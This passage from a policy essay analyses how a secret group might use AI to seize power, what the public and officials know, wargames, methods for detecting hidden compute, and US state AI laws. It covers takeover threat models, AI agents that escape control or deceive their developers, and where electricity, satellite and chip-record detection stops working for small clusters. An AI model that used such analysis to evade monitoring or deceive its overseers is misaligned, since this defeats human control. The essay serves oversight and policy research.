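| Delay | The government acts too late | Easier: officials cannot stop a plan they have not discovered |
| Holding on | The army, the public and foreign states cannot reverse the result | Harder: the group has had no chance to win supporters |

If each of the six conditions has a 50 percent chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the chance of all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 26 percent. nonplus gives all the company routes together a chance of 8 percent, which would require about 66 percent for each condition. Steckler is therefore right that a series of obstacles makes success unlikely even when none of them is insurmountable. But modest disagreements about each step produce a large disagreement about the result, and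 the group could also have several paths to choose from. The steps are also connected, since an AI that can design superior weapons can probably also plan the factories and mislead the inspectors.

Secrecy may raise or lower the group's overall chance of success. Suppose it raises the chances of control, agreement and delay from 50 to 70 percent each, but lowers the chances of force and holding on from 50 to 25 percent each. The overall chance then falls from 1.6 to about 1.1 percent. If secrecy lowers those two only to 40 percent, the overall chance rises to 2.7 percent. The result therefore depends on how much of the physical work the group can hide, which nobody has measured.

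The last condition is especially hard to meet for a group that acts early. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served human interests largely because they could not function without people taking part. They fear that this protection will erode as AI replaces people throughout society, even if nobody plans a coup. A secret group that acted soon after its breakthrough would take over a country where people still drove the lorries and ran the power stations, and those people could stop working. If the group waited until machines did these jobs, it would have to keep its lead and its secret for years, while other companies sold much of the AI that ran the country.

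A company can reduce this conflict by hiding only its aims. It could order robots, build factories and hire lawyers under its own name while keeping secret how capable its best system was and whom it obeyed. Many AI companies might do the same things for ordinary reasons. A basement team would first have to found or buy such a company. Tegmark's fictional Omegas did this through shell companies. For a real team, the new part of the plan would be getting thousands of suppliers, bankers and officials to deal with those companies for years without asking who owned them.

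## Surveys and exercises on what people would know, and the cost of learning late

People cannot resist or prepare for a takeover if they do not know that anyone has the AI to attempt one. Recent surveys show how much Americans know about the AI they can already use, but give little evidence of whether they would notice a system that its makers had hidden.

### What the public and officials know

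Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 48 percent said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI, up from 26 percent in 2022. Much of this familiarity seems shallow. In April, YouGov (2026) found that only 34 percent of Americans, and 41 percent of daily AI users, knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model". The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 and called their knowledge "broad, but not deep". Of those adults, 46 percent used AI tools at least weekly, while 44 percent had used them minimally or not at all.

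None of these surveys seems to have included questions about unreleased models or secret development. Pew's full report, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), covers chatbots, smart devices and opinions on AI's impact. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) mentions that Anthropic restricted a release in April, only as background to a survey of where voters stand in the dispute over AI rules.

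Pew finished its interviews one day before Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each. The earlier one ended on 20 March, when Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for more than three weeks but the public had not heard of it. The later one ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Even someone who had read everything published about AI could not have known about Mythos during the first two surveys, or about OpenAI's part in the attack during the third.

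Six in ten policymakers use AI at least once a day, mostly for background research, writing and brainstorming, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). Such frequent use may mislead them, because an official who uses a public chatbot every day could easily assume it is the best AI in existence.

*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports the results of a survey of about 70 questions. Many respondents were serving in the US government. Most respondents expected systems resembling AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches the best humans at every mental task) within a few years, and superintelligence soon afterwards. But someone who expects AGI in three years could still be unaware that a company has already built it.

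Evidence on Congress comes mainly from what its members say in public. *What Washington Says About AGI* reviews their statements and finds that three of the members with the strongest grasp of AI safety have a technical background. One is Bill Foster, a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s. Other members are worried too. At a meeting described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Such worry doesn't show how much lawmakers know. A better survey would ask them how far ahead of public models they think the companies' internal models are, then compare their answers with what the companies later disclose.

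### How the public falls behind in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes how public knowledge could lag behind internal progress. In January 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-2 that triples the pace of the company's research on algorithms. Tests suggest that Agent-2 could survive and copy itself if it escaped, so OpenBrain does not release it. Only the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials and a large number of Chinese spies know what it can do.

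China steals Agent-2 in February, and OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March. By May the president has seen an early version of Agent-3, but most academics, politicians and journalists still underestimate the pace of progress. Britain's AI Security Institute knows nothing about the model. OpenBrain had agreed to share models with the institute before deployment, but had defined "deployment" as external use only. In July the company announces AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3.

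The public finds out six months late, and by then OpenBrain has made as much algorithmic progress as would ordinarily take roughly 28 months. Its progress runs at roughly three times the ordinary pace for two months, four times for the next three and ten times in June, just before the July release (6 + 12 + 10 = 28).

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is a large operation throughout, beginning as a closed group with enormous data centres and gradually becoming something like a secret state programme. AI 2027 is only one possible story, and it says that events in 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. So far, real companies have been more open. Anthropic, for instance, announced Mythos six weeks after internal use began.

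### What players do in exercises

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game usually with 8 to 12 players. Two teams represented governments, two represented technology companies, and any team could keep its research secret.

The government teams tended to react late. While companies pursued AI that could transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did, some government players were still dealing with misinformation and data rules. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events and often surprised a team that thought it was winning. But several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn, and many players resisted the idea that one company could control the future.

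The designers wrote the rules to make companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so the game cannot show that real governments would be slow. Each turn covered two years, which is too long to show whether a government would notice a secret project within weeks. The players came mostly from AI companies, think tanks, universities and training courses, and the list of groups does not include a government.

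RAND has run exercises with real officials. In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, players acted as senior advisers to the US president after a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war, but if an AI had escaped human control, they would need China's help to shut down networks. They could not easily do both. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents had acted on their own. By then, a government that did not know such agents existed might have started a conflict with China while needing its help.

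In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), an American company itself tells the government that it has reached AGI and asks for support. The players then struggle to judge whether the claim is true. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third RAND scenario, about biological threats.

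European officials had similar trouble in the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had to manage a simulated crisis in which criminals used a government-backed model for cyberattacks. They had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them, and they spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand.

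| Exercise | Runs | Players | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | 43 | Usually 8–12 per game | Discovering rivals' secret research |
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | 4 | 50 in total, 17 of them current or former officials | Finding out who attacked |
| Two Moonshots (Predd and colleagues) | 6 | Designed for 10–16 per run | Checking a company's claim to have AGI |
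| Viral Uplift (Shenk and colleagues) | 10 | 119 in total, including senior officials | Getting early warning of biological threats |
| European exercises (Shamir and colleagues) | 3 | 15–20 officials per run | Judging a model without relying on its developer |

These exercises are weak evidence about when governments would notice a secret project. In Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European exercises, the organisers brief the players on the crisis at the start. A real government might not get a briefing, or might not believe it.

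They are somewhat better evidence about how officials would react, but the samples are small. If half of all possible groups would favour a certain response, four groups out of four would choose it one time in 16 by chance. The groups also share a script, and players risk nothing by recommending something bold. Girven, one of RAND's organisers, describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. The exercises work well for that purpose, since a government can write an emergency plan without knowing how likely the emergency is.

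### What people lose by learning late

People who learn of a risk only afterwards had no chance to refuse it. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. After calculations and arguments, they correctly concluded that it would not. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo expects a secret AGI project to have similar arguments, with fewer calculations and more speculation. The public had no say in how sure the physicists needed to be. Similarly, if a few dozen people started an AI system despite a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, about eight billion others would bear that risk without having heard of it.

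Late discovery also leaves less time to repair defences. The organisations that Anthropic chose to use Mythos for defence had a 63-day head start on the public. A hospital network that needed 30 days to test and install a software fix could finish within that head start if it was warned promptly. If it first learned of such a model from an attack, its machines would remain vulnerable for a month while the attacker was already exploiting them.

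Secrecy prevents outside experts from checking whether the system is safe. In *AI 2027*, tests of Agent-3's goals are inconclusive, but most people in the closed group believe it is safe and start using it to train its successor. More people might have found the flaw. If each of 30 insiders has a 1 percent chance of spotting a flaw, the group has about a 26 percent chance. If each of 10,000 outside researchers has a 0.01 percent chance, together they have about a 63 percent chance. These figures assume that people work independently, and in practice many would try the same things. But outsiders are less likely to share the insiders' assumptions, and their jobs do not depend on the answer.

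Finally, other people may no longer be able to stop the project or demand a share in its results. OpenBrain's weaker competitors ask for immediate regulation in July, but by then OpenBrain has the president's support, and they fail to slow it. They might have done better in January, when OpenBrain's lead was smaller and the president had not yet committed to supporting it.

### The case for secrecy

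Some information is dangerous to publish because nobody can take it back. Publishing a training method as cheap as the one Byrnes expects would let tens of thousands of people use it. Model weights pose a similar problem. In the second half of the European exercises, a company releases the weights of a model that is as capable as the first one and has few safeguards. The government then loses the leverage it had over the original developer. These risks are a strong reason to keep methods and weights secret, but a much weaker reason to hide that a system exists.

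A sudden announcement could also cause panic. People might withdraw money from banks that they thought an AI could hack, or demand hasty laws. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies will fear both this chaos and public anger at them. Fear of public anger is a poor reason for secrecy, since the anger may be justified. The European officials found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. A government could therefore tell banks which systems to protect before it told everyone how an attack would work.

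The most difficult argument is that openness may intensify the race to build AI. Bostrom reached this conclusion in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), but also found that openness may make it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits. A developer with a six-month lead can spend up to six months on safety and still finish first. If it shares its methods and the lead shrinks to one month, any safety measure that takes longer could let a less careful competitor win.

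Bostrom distinguishes kinds and degrees of openness. At the extreme, a laboratory could install webcams and microphones so that outsiders could listen to its research meetings. He thinks openness about safety techniques and a project's goals is probably beneficial. Sharing source code and scientific ideas is riskier, and even revealing what a system can do might speed up the AI race. He favours partial openness, which would let outsiders help with safety and supervise an organisation's plans.

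Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for much the same reason, but changed his mind. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not a company announces its progress, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. His argument is fairly convincing for a state with spies inside the company, but less so for other companies. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project shows that news of a rival's progress can change what a company does, though it doesn't show whether such news speeds up AI research overall or only redirects it.

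### Everyone, a few officials or no one

A developer with a powerful new system could tell everyone, tell a few officials with security clearances, or tell no one.

| What is at stake | Tell everyone | Tell a few cleared officials | Tell no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to the risk | Voters can object | Officials decide for them | None |
| Time to patch | All defenders get a warning, but so do attackers | Government can quietly warn the most exposed | None before the first attack |
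| Outside checks | Many researchers, if they also get access | A few experts with clearances | None |
| Power to stop or share | Legislatures, courts and the public can act | Mainly the executive can act | Only the developer |
| Effect on rivals | Greatest | Small, unless spies report it | Smallest, until something leaks |

Telling only a few officials about a secret project can protect it from scrutiny, although doing so did give the wartime government control over the atomic bomb project. Kokotajlo argues that even project leaders with bad intentions would want to inform the president. If they didn't, a whistleblower might persuade the White House to shut the project down, but a whistleblower looks like a traitor if the president already supports it. The officials may also be unable to tell whether the company's safety claims are true, as the players in Two Moonshots found, and every expert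 they bring in to help could leak the secret.

Kokotajlo would have companies tell the public what their best internal systems can do and publish their argument that these systems are safe, while keeping the weights secret. He would also have them give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, and let employees criticise the safety argument in public. This is close to Bostrom's partial openness, except that Bostrom is less sure about revealing capabilities. The main drawback is that rivals would learn what is possible, and could infer from that which research is worth copying. But the proposal would restore most of what people lose by learning late, without requiring companies to publish any code.

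Companies are unlikely to go this far voluntarily, so the plan probably depends on legal reporting duties. A basement team that wanted to stay hidden would ignore those duties too. A few officials already know about a secret state programme because they run it. Telling a few more would help only if the additional officials answered to somebody else, such as a court or a legislative committee that includes the opposition.

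## Studies of how a hidden project could be found

A team that ignores its reporting duties still needs electricity, chips and people, all of which can leave traces. Most studies of these traces examine whether states could check that their rivals were keeping an agreement to limit AI. They usually assume inspectors and legal powers that do not exist yet, so a secret project today would be less likely to be found than their figures suggest.

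### Electricity and heat

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that sixteen H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts. That is as much as 20 average American households, so the cluster would stand out on a home's meter. Among businesses, the pattern of use matters more than the amount. A customer's load factor, which is its average load divided by its peak, is about 0.5 for a typical business that closes at night and close to 1 for chips that train a model around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six typically had a load factor above 0.9. If the same share held for the 943,000 American commercial buildings that average more than 25 kilowatts, inspectors would have about 7,000 buildings to visit, and nearly all would be innocent.

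Utilities already search for hidden loads this way. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at some 4,000 sites, each using about as much as the 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power leaving its substations with the power recorded by customers' meters, and cut the theft by over 80 percent. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, and a civil-liberties group sued. Detailed meter readings also show when people are at home, so electricity use is one of the more intrusive signals if a government applies it to households.

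A cluster that shares a meter with a much larger business is harder to spot, so inspectors have to visit in person. Parshall calculates how many random visits they would need to make. If inspectors visit a fraction *f* of all possible sites and the project uses *k* of them, the chance of missing every one is (1 − *f*)^*k*. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years would need about 131 small clusters, which could be at any of 235,000 sites. Visiting 2.25 percent of the sites, or about 2,650 a year, would find at least one cluster with 95 percent probability. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 13 clusters, which raises the number of visits to about 24,000 a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the American workplace-safety agency makes.

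By the same formula, inspectors looking for a project at a single site would have to visit about 112,000 buildings a year. Random inspection therefore works well against a large scattered network but very badly against a project in one basement. The calculation assumes that the project uses the public grid and that inspectors always find it when they visit the right building.

### Satellite images

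Satellite images mostly reveal data centres through their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this signal weakens as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or very large chillers, which look odd on a fairly small building. A 1-megawatt site has cooling equipment like that of many commercial buildings, and a 100-kilowatt facility fits into a 12-metre container. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) suggests that infrared images may help find concealed sites because chips give off so much heat.

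The 10-megawatt limit will cover less as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, computing that takes 10 megawatts now will take 1 megawatt in about five years.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that electricity records also fail to reveal projects using around 100 kilowatts, since millions of ordinary businesses use that much. Parshall is more hopeful about finding projects that use around 25 kilowatts, mainly because he looks at the pattern of use and assumes access to trustworthy data. Both may be right about different projects, since a government can get such data from its own utilities to help find a private team at home, but can't rely on the records of a foreign state that is hiding its own programme.

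Outsiders can find some large data centres without any special powers. Epoch AI had used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the sites of about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It was looking only for large sites, and it told 404 Media, for *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing. Even a complete description of a building may not reveal which company rents the chips inside or how many it uses. Satellite images show little of what happens inside a building, so they don't invade privacy very much but are nearly useless for detecting a closed group in a data centre that everyone knows about.

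### Chips, cloud accounts and money

Sales records can account for more chips than satellite images can, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, though not always to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, so a hidden cluster could have at most about that many. A team running fifty chips in a basement could still go unnoticed, since it would have only one twenty-thousandth of the untraced chips.

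Large quantities of chips go missing. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* describes a case in which American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips towards China. Chips that reported their rough location would be harder to smuggle and would reveal little else about their owners. However, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that today's chips lack the necessary software and would probably not withstand tampering by a determined state. Tracking gaming GPUs as well would require a register of millions of private households.

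When a team rents chips, the cloud provider has records of who pays and how much they use. American law could apply to many of these records abroad. Weijers, Veld and Baker collected data on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value. Such records can expose an unknown customer with thousands of chips, but a customer with fifty looks like many other small firms. A company that owns its data centre leaves no such records. Checking what customers compute would expose their business secrets to the provider and perhaps to the government.

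Financial audits work best on large sums. An AI company that said it had spent a billion dollars on computing for weather forecasts would attract questions, but the chips for a basement project cost about $2.7 million, which is an ordinary equipment purchase. Searching for sums that small would require access to the accounts of a huge number of firms.

### Researchers, spies and insiders

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of verification, drew on 18 expert interviews and proposed six largely independent layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. Satellite images, financial audits and public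 information are only supplements, because a determined state could get around each of them.

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. They give no detection rates, and the technical layers still need a lot of research. Governments could start the other three layers much sooner, but how well these work depends on how many people take part in a project and how loyal they are. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, without counting the people who built the data centres. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their optimism does not apply to smaller projects.

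Georgii Flerov inferred the existence of the wartime bomb project from missing publications, but the same clue would be weaker in AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* points out that companies disclose most facts about their models voluntarily or not at all, so silence is normal. Hiring is a little more informative. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. People would talk if ten of those critical staff stopped answering their colleagues' messages, but probably nobody would notice if ten recent graduates did. To use this signal systematically, a state would have to track where thousands of people work.

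Intelligence agencies can combine all these clues and also recruit sources inside a project. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make human sources more important. Technical surveillance will become cheap, but AI will also produce a flood of false information, which people with first-hand knowledge can help to sort out. The loss of privacy is large and hard to see, since neither the targets nor the public usually learn what the agencies collected.

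The number of potential informants depends heavily on the project's design. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a scattered network would need technicians at tens of thousands of sites, and that nobody could guarantee that all of them would stay silent. This fits Parshall's figure of about 34,000 sites for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on clusters that obey a strict memory limit. But he thinks one or two full-time technicians might be enough for the 131 clusters in his smaller example, although electricians and other workers might also notice something strange.

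### The chance that at least one signal works

Several weak signals together can make detection likely. If four independent signals each have a 30 percent chance of revealing a project, the chance that none of them reveals it is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so the chance of detection is 76 percent. The table repeats the calculation for projects of three sizes. The percentages for individual signals are illustrative guesses, chosen to match the studies' findings about where each signal weakens.

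| Signal | 100-megawatt site | 1-megawatt site | Single room, fifty chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and heat | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| Satellite images | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Chip, cloud and money records | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| Insiders and intelligence | 70% | 40% | 15% |
| At least one of the four | 99.97% | 72% | 27% |
| At least one without insiders and intelligence | 99.9% | 53% | 15% |

Insiders add little to the chance of detecting the 100-megawatt site, because the physical signals would expose it anyway. For the single room, they account for almost half of the total chance of detection. If utilities searched for flat loads, as Parshall proposes, and this raised the chance of detecting the room through its electricity use to 50 percent, the total would rise to 60 percent. If Steven Byrnes is right that one gaming PC is enough, the electricity signal disappears as well, and only people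 could reveal the project.

The signals may also fail together. Suppose that half of all projects are protected by a state that controls the utility, the chip records and the police, so no signal detects them, and that each signal detects 60 percent of the rest. Each signal still detects 30 percent of all projects, but the chance that at least one detects a given project falls from 76 to 49 percent.

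The AI Futures Project estimated how much computing power China could acquire for a secret state programme if it began diverting chips one year before an agreement with the United States to slow AI, and if both governments acted competently. It gave 80 percent odds that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. That would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of Epoch AI's 20.2 million chips. Parshall calculated that 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, in about two years. The AI Futures Project's staff disagreed about its estimate and describe their uncertainty as substantial.

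Nuclear inspections have a better record. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes a detection probability of about 90 percent, in line with assessments by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It counts four secret programmes that came to light after 1990, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems, though weaker earlier ones did have them. This record leaves out any programmes that inspectors missed. A bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which have no everyday uses, while AI chips are ordinary commercial goods.

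The more a project hopes to gain, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter it. In Parshall's model, a rational group stays out only if its chance of being caught exceeds gain/(gain + penalty). If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must be above 90 percent. Hardly any achievable rate would deter a group that expects to dominate the world. Governments still have to choose a rate. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, each side in the test-ban talks of the early 1960s named the number of inspections it would accept, and both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed left out underground tests.

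### The proposed agreement to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an agreement that relies on nearly all of these signals. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so smaller owners could do little harm with known methods.

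The coalition would register the largest clusters first, covering those above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth, and would spend two years on the rest. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and lets members demand inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. Scher and colleagues rate each detection method by cluster size. They still consider whistleblowers, sales records and monitoring of the black market very useful for finding a foreign state's 16-chip clusters, but not satellites or electricity. They list no useful method for finding a single chip.

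Limits on computing power would not hold for long if methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, one chip could do the work of 16 current chips in about two and a half years. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better general training methods, training across scattered sites and more efficient AI chips, but would allow work on applications such as drug discovery. Officials would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

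Its drafters admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement, but it is still part of the current debate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, dated 1 December 2026, Lifland (2026) named it as one of two deals that the United States should try to negotiate after pausing AI research. He was replying to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

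### Policing research

Byrnes's forecast is a serious problem for this plan. His guess about the computing needs of a brain-like AI works out at about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a quarter of the level at which monitoring would begin. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that much computing, so in *Foom & Doom 1* he expects that knowing where the giant data centres are and what code they run would help governments only marginally.

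Scher and colleagues largely agree about what would happen once such a method was known. They doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. They propose stopping the research before somebody finds the method, and the draft allows the coalition to extend its restrictions to brain-inspired AI. Byrnes calls regulating people who experiment with toy models and post the results online "a hell of an ask", and thinks it so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time.

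The number of officials needed for interviews depends on how many people the authorities have to watch. Suppose that each researcher has one interview a year, which takes two officials a day, and that an official works 220 days a year. Interviewing the 5,000 technical staff of the top companies would then require about 45 officials, and interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would require about 640. Scher and colleagues estimate that at least several million people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and interviewing ten million would require about 90,000 officials. The number of false suspects would also grow with the size of the group. If interviewers wrongly suspected 1 percent of innocent people, there would be 50 false suspects in the smallest group and 100,000 in the largest.

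Monitoring the smallest group is affordable, but it may be the wrong group to monitor. The people Byrnes worries about are often outside the top companies, and many of them describe their work as making AI more controllable or easier to interpret. He thinks they sincerely believe this and will convince regulators too. Officials would have to distinguish safety research from similar-looking work that was a step towards superintelligence, perhaps before the researchers themselves knew which they were doing.

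Past attempts to restrict research have had mixed results. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, though the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1975, biologists voluntarily ruled out some dangerous genetic experiments. The United States restricted cryptography as if it were a weapon until 1996, although academics had published the main ideas two decades earlier. A new AI training method would be more like cryptography than a nuclear weapons design, because a reader could use it without a plant to enrich uranium.

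A ban could still slow the field considerably. Most researchers want a legal job, a salary and publications, and few would continue without any of them. Fewer published ideas would also leave a secret team with less to build on. But the ban would be least effective against the few people willing to work in secret, and it would give governments new powers to watch scientists. Scher and colleagues accept that someone could abuse those powers, but argue that the present course might leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That is a good reason to accept some supervision of large laboratories, but a weaker reason to supervise everyone who owns a gaming PC, since the authorities would probably still miss the few people doing secret work.

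## Laws, evaluators and waiting periods for unreleased models

No government has adopted a ban like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. The few AI laws that cover models before release mostly require large companies to describe their risks and report accidents. Nearly all of these duties apply only above a size that a small secret project would never reach.

### California's rules on internal use

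California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, gives the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains one. The developer counts as "large" if it and any companies under the same control had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

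California requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they review the risks before using a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot request these summaries, and only staff in the office with a specific need to know may read them.

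This is better than telling no one, but the company writes both the assessment and the summary. A company that sped up its research fivefold could also make 15 months' worth of ordinary progress in the three months between summaries.

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Most types of incident the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it fitted that exception. The deadline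 would then have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI publicly admitted its part.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, but they don't have to share a report with an executive accused in it. Other employees can rely on an older state law when they report violations. Neither the new protection nor the anonymous channel covers going to a newspaper.

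The narrow definition of a covered employee matters in a small group. Suppose each of five people independently has a 20 percent chance of reporting serious wrongdoing, and legal protection raises this to 30 percent. If the law covers all five, the chance that everybody stays silent falls from 33 to 17 percent. If it covers only the one who works on safety and not the four ordinary engineers, that chance falls only to 29 percent.

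The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company it could apply to. A fine that size might lead a careless company to file its paperwork on time, but it is unlikely to do much more.

### Who falls below the thresholds

The basement team with fifty of the newer chips can perform about 10²⁴ FLOP a year, so it would need a century to train a frontier model as California defines it. To do so in one year, it would need about 8,000 H100s. The brain-like AI Steven Byrnes envisions would fall below the threshold by a factor of 40,000. The law would probably not cover the team if it improved somebody else's model either, because a frontier developer has to use, or intend to use, that much computing power itself. It would probably also not cover thieves who only ran stolen weights, because they would not have trained a model.

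A company can also have a lot of money but no revenue, like Safe Superintelligence with its $3 billion. At Colossus 2's average cost, $1 billion of hardware would give such a company about 31,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. That would make it a frontier developer but not a large one, since investors' money is not revenue. It would have to report incidents, not retaliate against whistleblowers, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it would not have to publish a framework or tell the state about internal use, and the fines in SB 53 apply only to large developers.

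California's legislators knew about this gap and wrote into the law that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. A closed group inside a big company is not exempt for being small, because the law counts the whole company's revenue.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) copies much of California's law, including both thresholds, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and requires the state's agreement for them to report on internal use less often than every three months. Repeat violations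 can cost up to $3 million each.

The RAISE Act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York until they file a disclosure statement. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. The duty to file applies even before a model is finished, but the statement identifies only the company and its owners and doesn't list its models. A company could therefore file a complete statement while a closed group inside it hid the company's best system. The act lets officials add reporting rules, which could close part of this gap.

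In other respects the RAISE Act is narrower than SB 53. It has no whistleblower section, exempts New York universities that do academic research, and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A group that trained and used a model entirely in California would have no duties under the act.

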